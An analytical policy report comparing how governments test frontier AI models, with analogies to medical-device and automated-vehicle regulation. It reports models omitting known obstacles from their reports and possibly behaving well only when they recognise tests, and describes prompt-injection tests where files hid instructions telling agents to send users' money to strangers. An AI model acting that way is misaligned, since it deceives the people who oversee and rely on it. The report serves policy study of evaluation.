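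A testing law would give developers a stronger reason to grant access, because a developer that withheld a model could lose the right to sell it in Britain. But the law wouldn't fully solve the problem that arose in September. If British law required a company to share a model and the White House asked it not to, the company might keep the model from British customers until the US review ended.

### One model, three scores

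AISI's co-operation with other governments began with an agreement with its US counterpart, and AISI reported that joint testing had started under it. In November 2024 the two became founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, along with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. In December 2025 members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network compares and improves testing methods but doesn't approve models.

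For its first exercise, in October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They used public benchmarks, two of which were probably already too easy to separate good models, because they wanted to compare the testers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these results:

| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
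|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (share correct) | 96.2%; 89.9% before debugging | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the maths problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same examples, but their scores were at first 6.5 points apart. The institutes shared their code and transcripts and traced the differences to how the software picked out the model's final answer and how long that answer could be. Presumably Singapore's software had cut off or misread some correct answers.

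The reading test includes questions that have no answer in the text, to see whether a model will invent one. Its F1 score combines precision and recall, so it penalises both including wrong material and omitting correct material. The testers deliberately used different prompts for this test. The US asked the model to reason first and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. Singapore and the UK gave only basic instructions, though Singapore added four examples.

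Both approaches are valid. The US result is closer to what the model can do with expert help, while the UK result is closer to what an ordinary user might get. But if a law had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed the US test and failed the other two.

### Translation and automated judges

In the second exercise, published in February 2025, Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the set of up to 699 prompts per language, which covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions). Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's, but the report doesn't identify which model was which.

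Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and sometimes much weaker. In Japan's own analysis, attacks that tried to override a model's instructions succeeded against the same model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% of the time in English. A regulator that tested only in English would have badly underestimated the risk to Japanese users.

A translated prompt did not always test the same thing. One prompt involved the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers of the Cantonese test noted that this copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a request to copy the poem no longer tested misuse there. Reviewers could also disagree about similar answers. English and French versions of an answer about disabling copyright protection had much the same content, but only the French reviewer thought the answer was detailed enough to act on.

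The institutes also had another language model rate the answers, to see whether it could replace human reviewers. Its ratings differed from theirs in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15% of Telugu ones. In these cases, the answer often began with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the model rated it acceptable because of the warning.

Japan's figures show how this would affect a pass mark. Of 400 answers from one model, human reviewers found 81 unacceptable, but the automated judge rejected only 41 of those. It rejected none that the humans accepted. The share of acceptable answers was about 80% according to the humans and 90% according to the judge, so with a pass mark of 85% the model would have failed under human review and passed under the automated judge. The human reviewers could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have drawn their ratings closer to the judge's.

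### Tests of AI agents

The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Nine members took part. The United States did not, although the hacking tests used software from CAISI. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

Singapore led tests of two AI agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, a user asked for something harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agents passed about 46% and 23% of tasks on average. These figures are hard to interpret because an agent could fail either by doing harm or by refusing a harmless task.

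Passing a test didn't always mean that an agent was safe, either. The Canadian team found that hidden instructions worked less often in Farsi than in English, probably because the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. Automated judges were also less reliable in this exercise than in the second. The two judges' verdicts differed from those of people in about 23% and 28% of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

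AISI led the hacking tests, working with the EU's AI Office and Australia. They gave two open models, E and F, ten attempts at each task in two public task sets, then changed one setting at a time. The choice of task set affected the results most. With the standard prompt, Model E solved 67.5% of one set and 10.5% of the other. Neither changing the prompt nor removing a tool had a significant effect overall, although changing the prompt did in the first exercise. Doubling the computing budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) barely helped.

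That last result may be out of date. AISI argued in 2026 that tests of agents need to account for how much computation the agents can use, and Astra's long runs on the Zero Energy network support this view.

Faults in the test environment also lowered scores. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the test computer couldn't reach a file available online, and both agents failed all ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. More capable agents might have worked around these faults, but a regulator could still mistake low scores from a broken test for evidence that a model isn't dangerous.

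The report on the exercise contradicts itself about the effect of temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random when raised. In the detailed analysis, raising the temperature hurt Model E's performance and had little effect on Model F's. The summary reverses the two models, as does AISI's web page. The detailed analysis is more likely to be right, because it shows that Model E's average score on one set of exercises fell by 39.1% between the lowest and highest temperatures. A regulator who relied on the summary would have taken more care over the temperature setting for the wrong model.

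### Who can repeat the tests

These exercises also show which institutes can run tests themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the documented role of every member in the three published exercises and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya contributed ten new fraud tasks and reviewed the Kiswahili results, but there is no record of it running a model. In the third exercise, the EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed.

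The institutes may be able to do more than the published record shows. But an institute that can't run a test has to trust the one that did. In the first exercise, the testers could explain their different scores only with shared code and transcripts, so a certificate with only the final score would have hidden the problem.

The exercises also relied mostly on open-weight models, which governments can test without the developer's permission. The exercises therefore provide little evidence that a developer would let ten governments examine an unreleased frontier model.

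### Whether voluntary access is enough

Supporters of the UK's approach can argue that AISI is able to change its tests whenever models change, without waiting for new legislation, and that developers may be more candid with an institute that can't fine them or block a launch. AISI tested Astra before its release. The European Commission has so far announced only requests for information despite its far stronger powers, though the comparison is a little unfair because those powers are new.

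Security is another argument for sharing unreleased models with only a few trusted testers. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, studied the risks of giving outsiders access to closed models. Evaluators may keep their access indefinitely if there are no standard procedures for monitoring and revoking it, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. This gives some support to the White House's wish to secure American systems first, but it doesn't explain why AISI in particular should wait.

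The main objection is that AISI's access depends on the goodwill of companies and of the US government. If AISI has to wait for an American review, its timetable also depends on CAISI. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had no permanent leader and had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

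AISI's dependence on developers for access could also discourage it from publishing findings that embarrass them. Its reports on Astra and on cheating suggest this hasn't happened so far, but outsiders can't see what it leaves out.

The UK has shown that a government can learn a lot about unreleased models without a law. But it can't guarantee that it will get to test any particular model, and it could well miss the ones that matter most. The stated American reason for withholding models was security, which applies most strongly to the models that are best at hacking.

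## Medical devices and automated vehicles: tests tied to a defined use

Unlike AISI, the regulators of medical devices, and of cars in Europe and Japan, can keep a product off the market until its maker produces evidence that it is safe. They know what evidence to ask for because each product has a defined use, whereas a general-purpose model has no single use. For example, a regulator can check whether software recognises skin cancer in photographs, or whether a car drives itself safely on a motorway.

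### Intended use, risk class and evidence

A device maker starts by stating the product's intended use: what it does, which patients it is for and who will use it. Suppose a company states that its software helps dermatologists judge photographs of moles. It can then work out which patients to include in a study, which mistakes matter most, and how the software should compare with a dermatologist working alone. The statement also limits what the company can sell. To sell the software to the public as a home test, the company needs new evidence, because the original study didn't test it with untrained users.

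The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high), as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. Most low-risk devices need no review before sale. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually files a "510(k)" submission to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If no comparable device exists, the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can use the "De Novo" route. High-risk devices generally need full premarket approval, which requires the maker to supply its own evidence of safety and effectiveness, often from clinical trials.

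The 510(k) route applies a relative standard, as OpenAI did with Astra, and has the same weakness, although the FDA makes the comparison for devices and OpenAI made its own.

The FDA also expects makers of AI devices to test on data that was not used in training and that generally comes from different sites. China's content standard is looser on this point, because companies can use their question bank to improve a model and then retest it.

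### Change control plans

A maker normally needs new authorisation before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. If the maker retrains the device's software every few months, that could mean a new submission each time. A 2022 law therefore lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and the tests that each must pass. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) divides the plan into three parts. The first describes the specific changes. The second is a protocol for developing, testing and installing them, with pass marks fixed in advance. The third assesses the changes' benefits and risks and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

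The company with the mole software might plan to retrain it every year on new photographs. The plan could require each new version to detect at least 95% of melanomas in an independent test set before it replaces the old one. The FDA reviews the plan together with the original device. If next year's version detects 96%, the company can install it without a new submission, though it has to record the change and update the label. If the following year's version detects 93%, the company can't install it under the plan. It also can't use the plan to add eczema diagnosis, because the plan doesn't list it.

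Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under federal law, and the FDA could seize the product or seek an injunction. To guard against gradual drift, the law also says that if a competitor claims its device is equivalent to the mole software, it must compare its device with the version the FDA originally reviewed, before any changes under the plan.

Change control rules for medical devices are much better than the state AI laws at settling when a test must be repeated. In California, the developer is the first to judge whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. Under device law, a significant change needs new authorisation unless the FDA has already approved that change and its test.

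Few companies use the plans, however. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that researchers identified as authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. This may be partly because the final guidance came out only in December 2024. Another likely reason is that a maker has to know in advance what it will change. That would be a bigger obstacle for frontier developers, who often learn what a new model can do only after they have trained it.

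### Device law and the EU's AI Act

In the EU, a medical device maker must complete a conformity assessment before selling a device. For most devices above the lowest risk class, the assessment involves a "notified body". This is an independent organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has designated to check products.

The AI Act builds on that system. If an AI system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body, the Act classifies it as high-risk. The maker then has to meet the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The notified body checks these as part of the device assessment, so the maker doesn't need a second certificate from a separate AI regulator. These extra requirements start to apply in August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed applying the Act's requirements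 to medical devices mainly through device law instead.

When the device contains a general-purpose model, the AI Office still supervises the model's developer, which has separate duties under Articles 53 and 55. The notified body examines the device, and neither has to repeat the other's work.

### One audit for five regulators

Device makers that sell in several countries used to face a separate inspection for each. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, a recognised auditing organisation inspects the manufacturer once against the requirements of all participating regulators. The members are Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, according to FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*. The EU, the UK, Singapore and the World Health Organization are official observers. The seven affiliates include South Korea and Kenya, which, like the UK, belong to the network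 of AI institutes.

The audit covers the company's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and correcting its products. It doesn't test whether a particular device works. The Illinois audit of AI developers is similar in this respect, but device regulators also review the products themselves.

Each regulator decides how to use the report. The FDA may accept it instead of a routine inspection, but still inspects companies for compliance with its rules on radiation from electronic products. Australia treats it as part of the evidence for allowing a device on the market, and Brazil uses it in its own assessments before and after sale, according to the certification company BSI. Canada accepts only this audit from manufacturers that sell there. All five regulators still decide for themselves which class a device belongs to, whether the clinical evidence is good enough, and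 whether to allow its sale.

Even this limited form of sharing took years. An international forum of device regulators set up a working group in 2012, the pilot ran from 2014 to 2016, and the results came out in June 2017. The regulators already ran similar inspections that they could merge, which AI regulators mostly don't have yet.

### Type approval and self-certification

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in Europe or Japan, it needs type approval. An authority, usually relying on a technical service, checks a representative vehicle against the rules and issues a certificate that covers every car of that type. In the United States, manufacturers don't need government approval before sale and instead certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can then buy and test cars, investigate defects and order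 recalls.

Type approval makes mutual recognition possible. Under a 1958 UN agreement, each country chooses which UN vehicle regulations to apply and must accept approvals that other participating countries have issued under those regulations. For example, a headlamp approved in Germany can go on sale in Japan without a second test.

The United States is not a party to the 1958 Agreement, largely because it uses self-certification. The US government issues no approvals for other countries to recognise, and accepting foreign ones would introduce a system that American law doesn't use. The United States belongs instead to a parallel 1998 agreement, whose members write common technical requirements called global technical regulations. Each country enforces these in its own way, and none has to accept another's approvals.

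On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules for fully automated driving under both agreements. Both sets of rules include vehicles that can operate with nobody ready to take over, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. The regulation used for approvals, No. 185, covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and light four-wheeled vehicles, according to the vehicle-rules database GlobalAutoRegs. A new UN regulation normally enters into force six months after the UN formally notifies the participating countries, so this one should take effect in early 2027.

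UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says the rules are meant to prevent "fragmented national approaches", but they will probably do so only in part. GlobalAutoRegs records that, during the drafting, one delegate described a national regulation that was based on the draft but added more detailed provisions. Older rules also assume a human driver, and by June expert groups had proposed 92 amendments to 88 existing regulations. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation (FIA), calls the new rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "definitive validation" of the technology.

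### 275 million miles

The drafters couldn't require each system to drive until it had proved itself safe, because that would take too many miles. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), from the American research institute RAND, estimates that a developer would need about 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a driverless car causes deaths no more often than human drivers do.

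The calculation uses the 3/n rule applied earlier to AI tests. RAND counts 32,719 road deaths in the United States in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

One death during testing would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the developer changed the software after ten years, it would also have to argue that the earlier miles still counted. More common harms can be measured over far fewer miles. The same report gives a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a developer would need only about 3.9 million injury-free miles to show that its system matches that rate.

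Large robotaxi fleets have since driven distances on this scale, but mostly with paying passengers on public roads. That evidence is valuable, though it can't serve as a test before release.

The UN rules therefore combine several kinds of evidence. Manufacturers must make a safety case and run a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that they must also use credible tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and that monitoring continues after deployment.

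Scenario testing avoids the mileage problem because engineers can create rare events as often as they need. They can simulate thousands of versions of a child running out from behind a parked van, varying the speed, distance and light. They can then repeat a few of these runs on a track with a dummy to check that the simulator predicts what the real car does. Scenario testing doesn't reveal dangers that nobody thought to simulate, which is a good reason to keep monitoring the cars in use.

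AI developers already use some of these methods. AISI's hacking exercise is a scenario test, and OpenAI has proposed safety cases for training runs. But vehicle regulators have two advantages. First, the driving task has limits. A manufacturer can restrict its system to certain roads, speeds and weather, then choose scenarios that cover those conditions reasonably well. A customer of a general-purpose model can use it for tasks as different as tax advice and network administration.

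The second advantage is a human benchmark, since a country's road deaths show the level of risk people currently tolerate. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often office workers secretly break into another company's servers. The rate is presumably tiny, and even if a regulator knew it, the regulator would still have to decide whether an AI agent doing the work of a thousand people should meet the same rate per task.

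Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, and authorities in Europe and the United States approved the cars. Researchers found the difference in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, but independent measurement in normal use is a sensible check in both cases.

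### When the device contains a general-purpose model

The FDA has started to consider how its method could work for devices built on models such as Astra. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper with 26 questions and invited comments until 19 October. The paper isn't guidance and changes no policy, according to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

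The FDA's discussion paper keeps the principle that the maker must test the finished device, "not the foundation model standing alone", as quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other companies build on. The paper outlines two scales for judging risk. The first runs from giving information, through directing the user to act, to acting without supervision. The second measures how much harm a wrong answer could cause. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" may not move a product down the first scale.

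Nobody can test every question a patient might type, so the FDA draws on the way medicine examines doctors. The maker would first test the device's competence on benchmarks, then confirm the results in realistic clinical conditions, for instance by running the device silently alongside normal care and comparing its answers with the doctors'. Not every device would need a prospective clinical trial.

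Two of the ten proposed benchmark elements resemble alignment evaluations. One tests whether the device stays within its purpose under manipulation, hidden instructions and long conversations, and counts excessive refusal as a failure. The other, for AI agents, tests whether the device plans within safe limits and stops for human approval before irreversible steps. Graders, whether people or another language model, would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model developer. An independent language model could still grade inaccurately, as the AI institutes' joint exercises showed.

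The paper doesn't explain how makers should derive acceptance criteria, the results that count as a pass, for devices whose answers vary. Lenz (2026) criticises this omission in *Regulating a Moving Target* and says the question should come before the choice of test.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports this because early studies can bankrupt a company and test only one version of a model. Lenz says the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade, and that the proposed monitoring may require new legal powers. The trade seems reasonable for a tool that suggests creams for poison ivy. It is much harder to justify for one that tells people whether their chest pain is an emergency, since monitoring would detect the error only after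 a patient had gone without care.

### A triage tool and an update to its model

Suppose a software company pays to use a large developer's general-purpose model and builds a tool for clinics with it. The tool writes consultation notes and sorts patients' messages into emergencies, same-day cases and routine ones.

The FDA may not regulate the note-writing, because clinical documentation can fall outside the legal definition of a device. Sorting messages is different, because the tool directs what staff do next and a mistake could kill someone. The company tests this function on 1,000 past messages, 200 of which were emergencies. It decides beforehand that the tool may miss at most four emergencies, or 2%, and the tool misses three. With only 200 emergencies in the test, the true miss rate could still be nearly 4%. The FDA reviews the evidence on the finished tool, including the company's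 own instructions and filters, and clears the tool.

Six months later the developer replaces the model. If the contract lets the company stay on the old version for a while, it can repeat its test before switching. If the tool misses nine emergencies with the new model, the company should keep the old version, though it can do so only until the developer retires it. If the tool misses two, and the company has an approved change control plan that covers new versions of the model, it can switch without going back to the FDA.

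The developer might also update the model without telling anyone. The clinics would then be using a changed device before its maker had tested it. In its paper, the FDA asks how makers should handle this, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists it among the ways a device may change after sale. Innolitics suggests repeating a test every night to catch unannounced changes. It also advises companies to negotiate for fixed versions and advance notice, though a small company may not have the bargaining power to get them.

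Suppose the new version passes the triage test but, like GPT-6.2 Astra, more often leaves known obstacles out of its reports. In a clinic, it might fail to retrieve a patient's list of medicines, then write a confident note that doesn't mention the failure. The company could learn of this tendency from the developer's system card, if that update has one, or by testing its product's notes for omissions. But the company usually can't see the model's full chain of thought or the developer's test records, so it would struggle to tell whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

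The FDA's paper suggests a partial remedy, a voluntary master file in which the developer describes the model to the FDA in confidence. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission, but wouldn't necessarily be able to read it. The suggested contents include known failure modes, safeguards and commitments about updates, but apparently don't mention alignment evaluations by name. In Europe, Article 53 of the AI Act gives device makers a right to some documentation about the model. The minimum list includes architecture, input formats and training data, but not the results of safety tests.

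In the United States, nobody has to test whether the updated model tends to hide problems in clinical notes. The FDA can consider how the note-writing affects the triage, but it doesn't otherwise review the notes. The state AI laws that apply to the developer concern catastrophic risks, and an incomplete note is too minor to count. EU law has a similar gap if the note-writing isn't a medical device, because the AI Office looks for systemic risk. Yet the same model may run in hundreds of products, and each maker tests only its own, so a small flaw could affect a very large number of patients.

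A bank that used the model to draft credit decisions would face even less specific requirements. In April 2026, US supervisors replaced their guidance on how banks should validate models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI and sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers.

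## One release under all the rules: where they differ and why

No regulator can tie a general-purpose model to a single intended use, so each government has chosen its own trigger for testing. A hypothetical release illustrates the differences. A US developer with $2 billion in annual revenue starts training a closed model on 1 October 2026. Training uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP at a constant speed over 100 days, and the company releases the model worldwide on 1 March 2027. The model is the company's first above any compute threshold. The company has signed the EU's Code of Practice but not the White House Accord.

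### The release, date by date

The dates below assume the rules stay as they were in early December 2026. Several bills in Congress would add mandatory audits or pre-deployment evaluations, but none had become law when Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, reviewed them late in the year.

| Date | Regime | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| By about 1 October 2026 | EU | Notice to the Commission that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP |
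| From 1 October | California | A published safety framework; confidential summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| 1 January 2027 | New York, Illinois | A disclosure statement and a fee; summaries of risks from internal use; in New York, a framework |
| 30 January | US federal | Nothing; voluntary government access could start now |
| 1 February | UK | Nothing; AISI would need the model by now to have 20 working days with it |
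| 15 February | EU | Confirmation of the safety framework |
| 22 February | EU | An unredacted copy of the framework for the AI Office |
| Before launch | China | The company's own content test, tests by officials and an accepted filing, if the public in mainland China can use the model |
| 1 March | California, New York, Illinois | A public report on the model and its risk assessments |
| 1 March, or 22 March with an interim report | EU | The full Model Report for the AI Office |
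| No fixed date | South Korea | Results of the company's risk assessment for the ministry, if the model meets all the conditions |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois | A framework; the yearly audit duty begins |

The EU's first deadline comes so early because a training run of this size passes 10^25 FLOP on its fifth day, and the company knows before the run starts that it will.

New York and Illinois come closest to an American precondition for release. From 1 January, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement, according to the texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It doesn't cover tests, so both states allow a developer that has filed one to release a model that failed a safety test. In Illinois, the penalty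 for not filing is $1,000 a day on top of the unpaid fee. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.02% of this company's revenue.

Illinois delays the framework and audit requirements but not the public report, so the report seems to be due in March. It has to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois won't require for another ten months, but this company can use its Californian framework.

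Co-operating with the federal government could bring the state deadlines forward. Under the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the third party's main purpose is to evaluate it, so lending the model to government testers triggers no report. But if the company gives the model to a power company on 1 February as one of the federal scheme's "trusted partners", and the power company uses it to secure its network, the public report is probably due that day. New York and Illinois define deployment in nearly the same way.

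The Accord's deadlines don't bind this company. They may still affect it, because voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of companies that never signed them, according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name* (2026).

### Alignment tests and the power to stop the launch

None of these eight regimes clearly requires an alignment evaluation. The EU comes closest, since the company has to assess the risk of loss of control and normally has to bring in outside evaluators. But the company could argue that testing the model's capabilities is enough. AISI would probably run an alignment evaluation if the company shared the model, but a developer of this size may have no agreement with AISI.

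Only China could hold back the launch until officials were satisfied, and only for the public in mainland China. Officials would check for prohibited content. An American company might well leave China out of its worldwide release.

The Commission could restrict or withdraw the model, but it might not get the full explanation of the test results until three weeks after launch. Executive Order 14409 gives the US government no power to stop the release. The government could use export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June 2026, but the company would have no published standard to help it predict this. South Korea could order the company to correct a violation and fine it about $20,000 if it refused, while Britain could only ask the company to delay the release.

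### Three changes to the facts

If the company had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the three state laws and South Korea's safety duties would not apply unless later fine-tuning took the total above 10^26. The EU's and China's duties would all still apply, and the federal review could still cover the model if it scored high enough on the secret hacking benchmark.

CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models had used more than 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen had used between 10^25 and 10^26. By those estimates, the EU's threshold of 10^25 covers about six times as many models as California's threshold of 10^26. The real ratio may be smaller, because companies rarely publish their training compute, so the count could be missing the largest recent models.

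Now suppose the company publishes the weights of the original model. It must still file the state reports and meet the EU's evaluation duties. But a staged release to trusted partners no longer makes sense, the Commission couldn't retrieve downloaded copies if it ordered a withdrawal, and China's filing rules may not apply.

A small difference in wording also matters when weights are open. California and New York regulate people who have themselves used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The Illinois definition doesn't require them to have used that much themselves, and it counts the original training run towards a fine-tuned model's total. A start-up that fine-tunes the published weights on a few computers could therefore be a frontier developer in Illinois. The legislature probably didn't intend this, and a court might not read the act that way.

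Finally, suppose the company never releases the model but its staff use it to write code and run experiments. Chinese law exempts this, and the EU's duties apply only to some internal use. The 30 days of federal access never begin, because they depend on a release to partners. The state laws go further than the EU's. They require regular summaries of risks from internal use, and the framework must cover how the company reviews its assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally". South Korea's threshold could apply too.

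The EU therefore has the strictest rules for smaller models, though the American states may be stricter for models that a company keeps internal.

### Agreement on method and on scope

The table compares the regimes by the seven questions that any testing mandate has to answer. "States" means California, New York and Illinois.

| | States | US federal | EU | UK | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
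| Which models? | Over 10^26 FLOP | Strong hackers, by a secret benchmark | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designated | Those that developers share | Services for the public | Over 10^26 FLOP, if also advanced and risky |
| Who tests? | Developer | Government, if invited | Developer and, by default, outsiders | AISI, if invited | Developer, then officials | Developer |
| What access? | None required for testers | Up to 30 days before partners | Deep, under the Code | By agreement | Test accounts | Not specified |
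| What do they measure? | Catastrophic risks, by the developer's method | Mainly hacking | Four named risks and any others found | Misuse, hacking and alignment | 31 content risks | Risks the developer identifies |
| What is failure? | Developer's own limit | Unpublished | Developer's own limit | No pass mark | Published pass marks; officials may ask for more | Not specified |
| What follows? | Fine for breaking the framework | Nothing under the order | More protections and a new assessment | Developer decides | No public launch until fixed | Correction order |
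| When again? | New or substantially modified model | Unpublished | Trigger points the developer sets | By agreement | After important updates | Throughout the system's life |

CSIS concluded that rules on frontier AI are similar in how they govern a model but differ in which models and risks they cover. The first claim holds well for the documents it compared, since California, New York, Illinois and the EU's Code would all have the invented developer write a framework, assess and reduce risks, and disclose some information.

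But six of the nine documents in the CSIS sample were American state bills, one was a proposal by Anthropic, and none was a Chinese, South Korean or British law. China's method is quite different, because officials test the product themselves and a national standard sets pass marks. The US federal scheme relies more on access to the model than on documents about it. Even within its sample, CSIS found no agreement on third-party evaluation, and deciding who does the testing is a large part of governing a model.

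The rules now differ in scope mainly between the United States and Europe. The three state laws share a compute threshold, a revenue threshold and a definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. EU rules also cover harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

Suppose an agent built on the new model breaks into a company's servers in late March and copies its files, and nobody is hurt. The EU's Code gives the developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, or two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. (CSIS gives the Illinois deadline as 15 days, but the act sets it at 72 hours.) But the break-in could fall outside the two states' definition of a critical safety incident, in which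 case their rules would not require the developer to report it.

### Why the rules differ

Some of the differences come from limits on legal power. President Trump could invite developers to share their models, but he couldn't create a licensing system without authority from Congress. Legal limits don't explain California's case, because Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 over its design. The June directive against Anthropic also suggests that a government that is worried enough may find a legal power it can use.

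Governments tend to test for the risks they fear. China checks for subversion and discrimination, and the American benchmark measures hacking. But a government's fears are a poor guide to which tests it requires. The EU and all three states name loss of control as a risk, yet none of them clearly requires a test of whether a model tends to escape control. Chinese officials have also warned about loss of control, but China's tests for it are voluntary.

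National rivalry best explains why governments hesitate to share access, as the White House did with AISI in September. CSIS also links the administration's opposition to regulation to its aim of winning an AI race with China. But the White House briefly considered something stricter than a voluntary review during that race, after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's skill at finding software flaws. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, spoke of releasing such models "after they've been proven safe". China has kept its compulsory tests while competing in the same race.

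The effect of industry opposition is the easiest to trace, because it removed particular clauses from particular bills. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both lost their clauses on third-party evaluation, and CSIS reports that New York's clause had met fierce opposition. None of the later bills that CSIS studied in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes the "kill switch" requirement from SB 1047.

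Opposition doesn't always succeed. SB 53 became law even though Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association told Stateline that it was overly prescriptive and "untethered to measurable standards". The Illinois audit bill is a less clear exception, because OpenAI and Anthropic supported it and its auditor doesn't have to test a model. The state Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, which lists no House amendments. Those votes may only show that large developers accept a mild form of outside checking.

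Lekas's complaint points to the last explanation, immature measurement. Lawmakers struggle to write a precise alignment test when results depend as heavily on the set-up as AISI's did for Astra. This helps explain why no government has a pass mark for alignment, but it can't explain why governments chose different rules, since they all face the same immature science. Immature measurement is also only part of the reason there is no pass mark. The UN adopted rules for driverless cars without any single test that could prove them safe, and governments haven't agreed on a limit for hacking ability, even though it is easier to measure than alignment.

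Industry opposition seems to explain most of what American lawmakers dropped, and differing fears seem to explain most of the differences between Chinese and Western rules. Neither is enough to explain the U.S. federal scheme, which also reflects the limits on the president's legal power.

### What fragmentation costs and yields

The most serious problem is gaps in coverage. If a model were trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and sold only in the United States, its developer would have no testing or disclosure duties under the three state laws, however dangerous the model was.

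The three states' rules duplicate less work than developers suggest, because one system card can serve as the public report in all of them. The trade group CCIA has estimated what preemption would save, but its estimate covers far too many laws to show what this duplication costs. More of the duplication is international. The hypothetical developer might have to assess four risks for the EU, prepare thousands of content questions for China, and lend engineers to help testers in Washington and London run similar hacking exercises.

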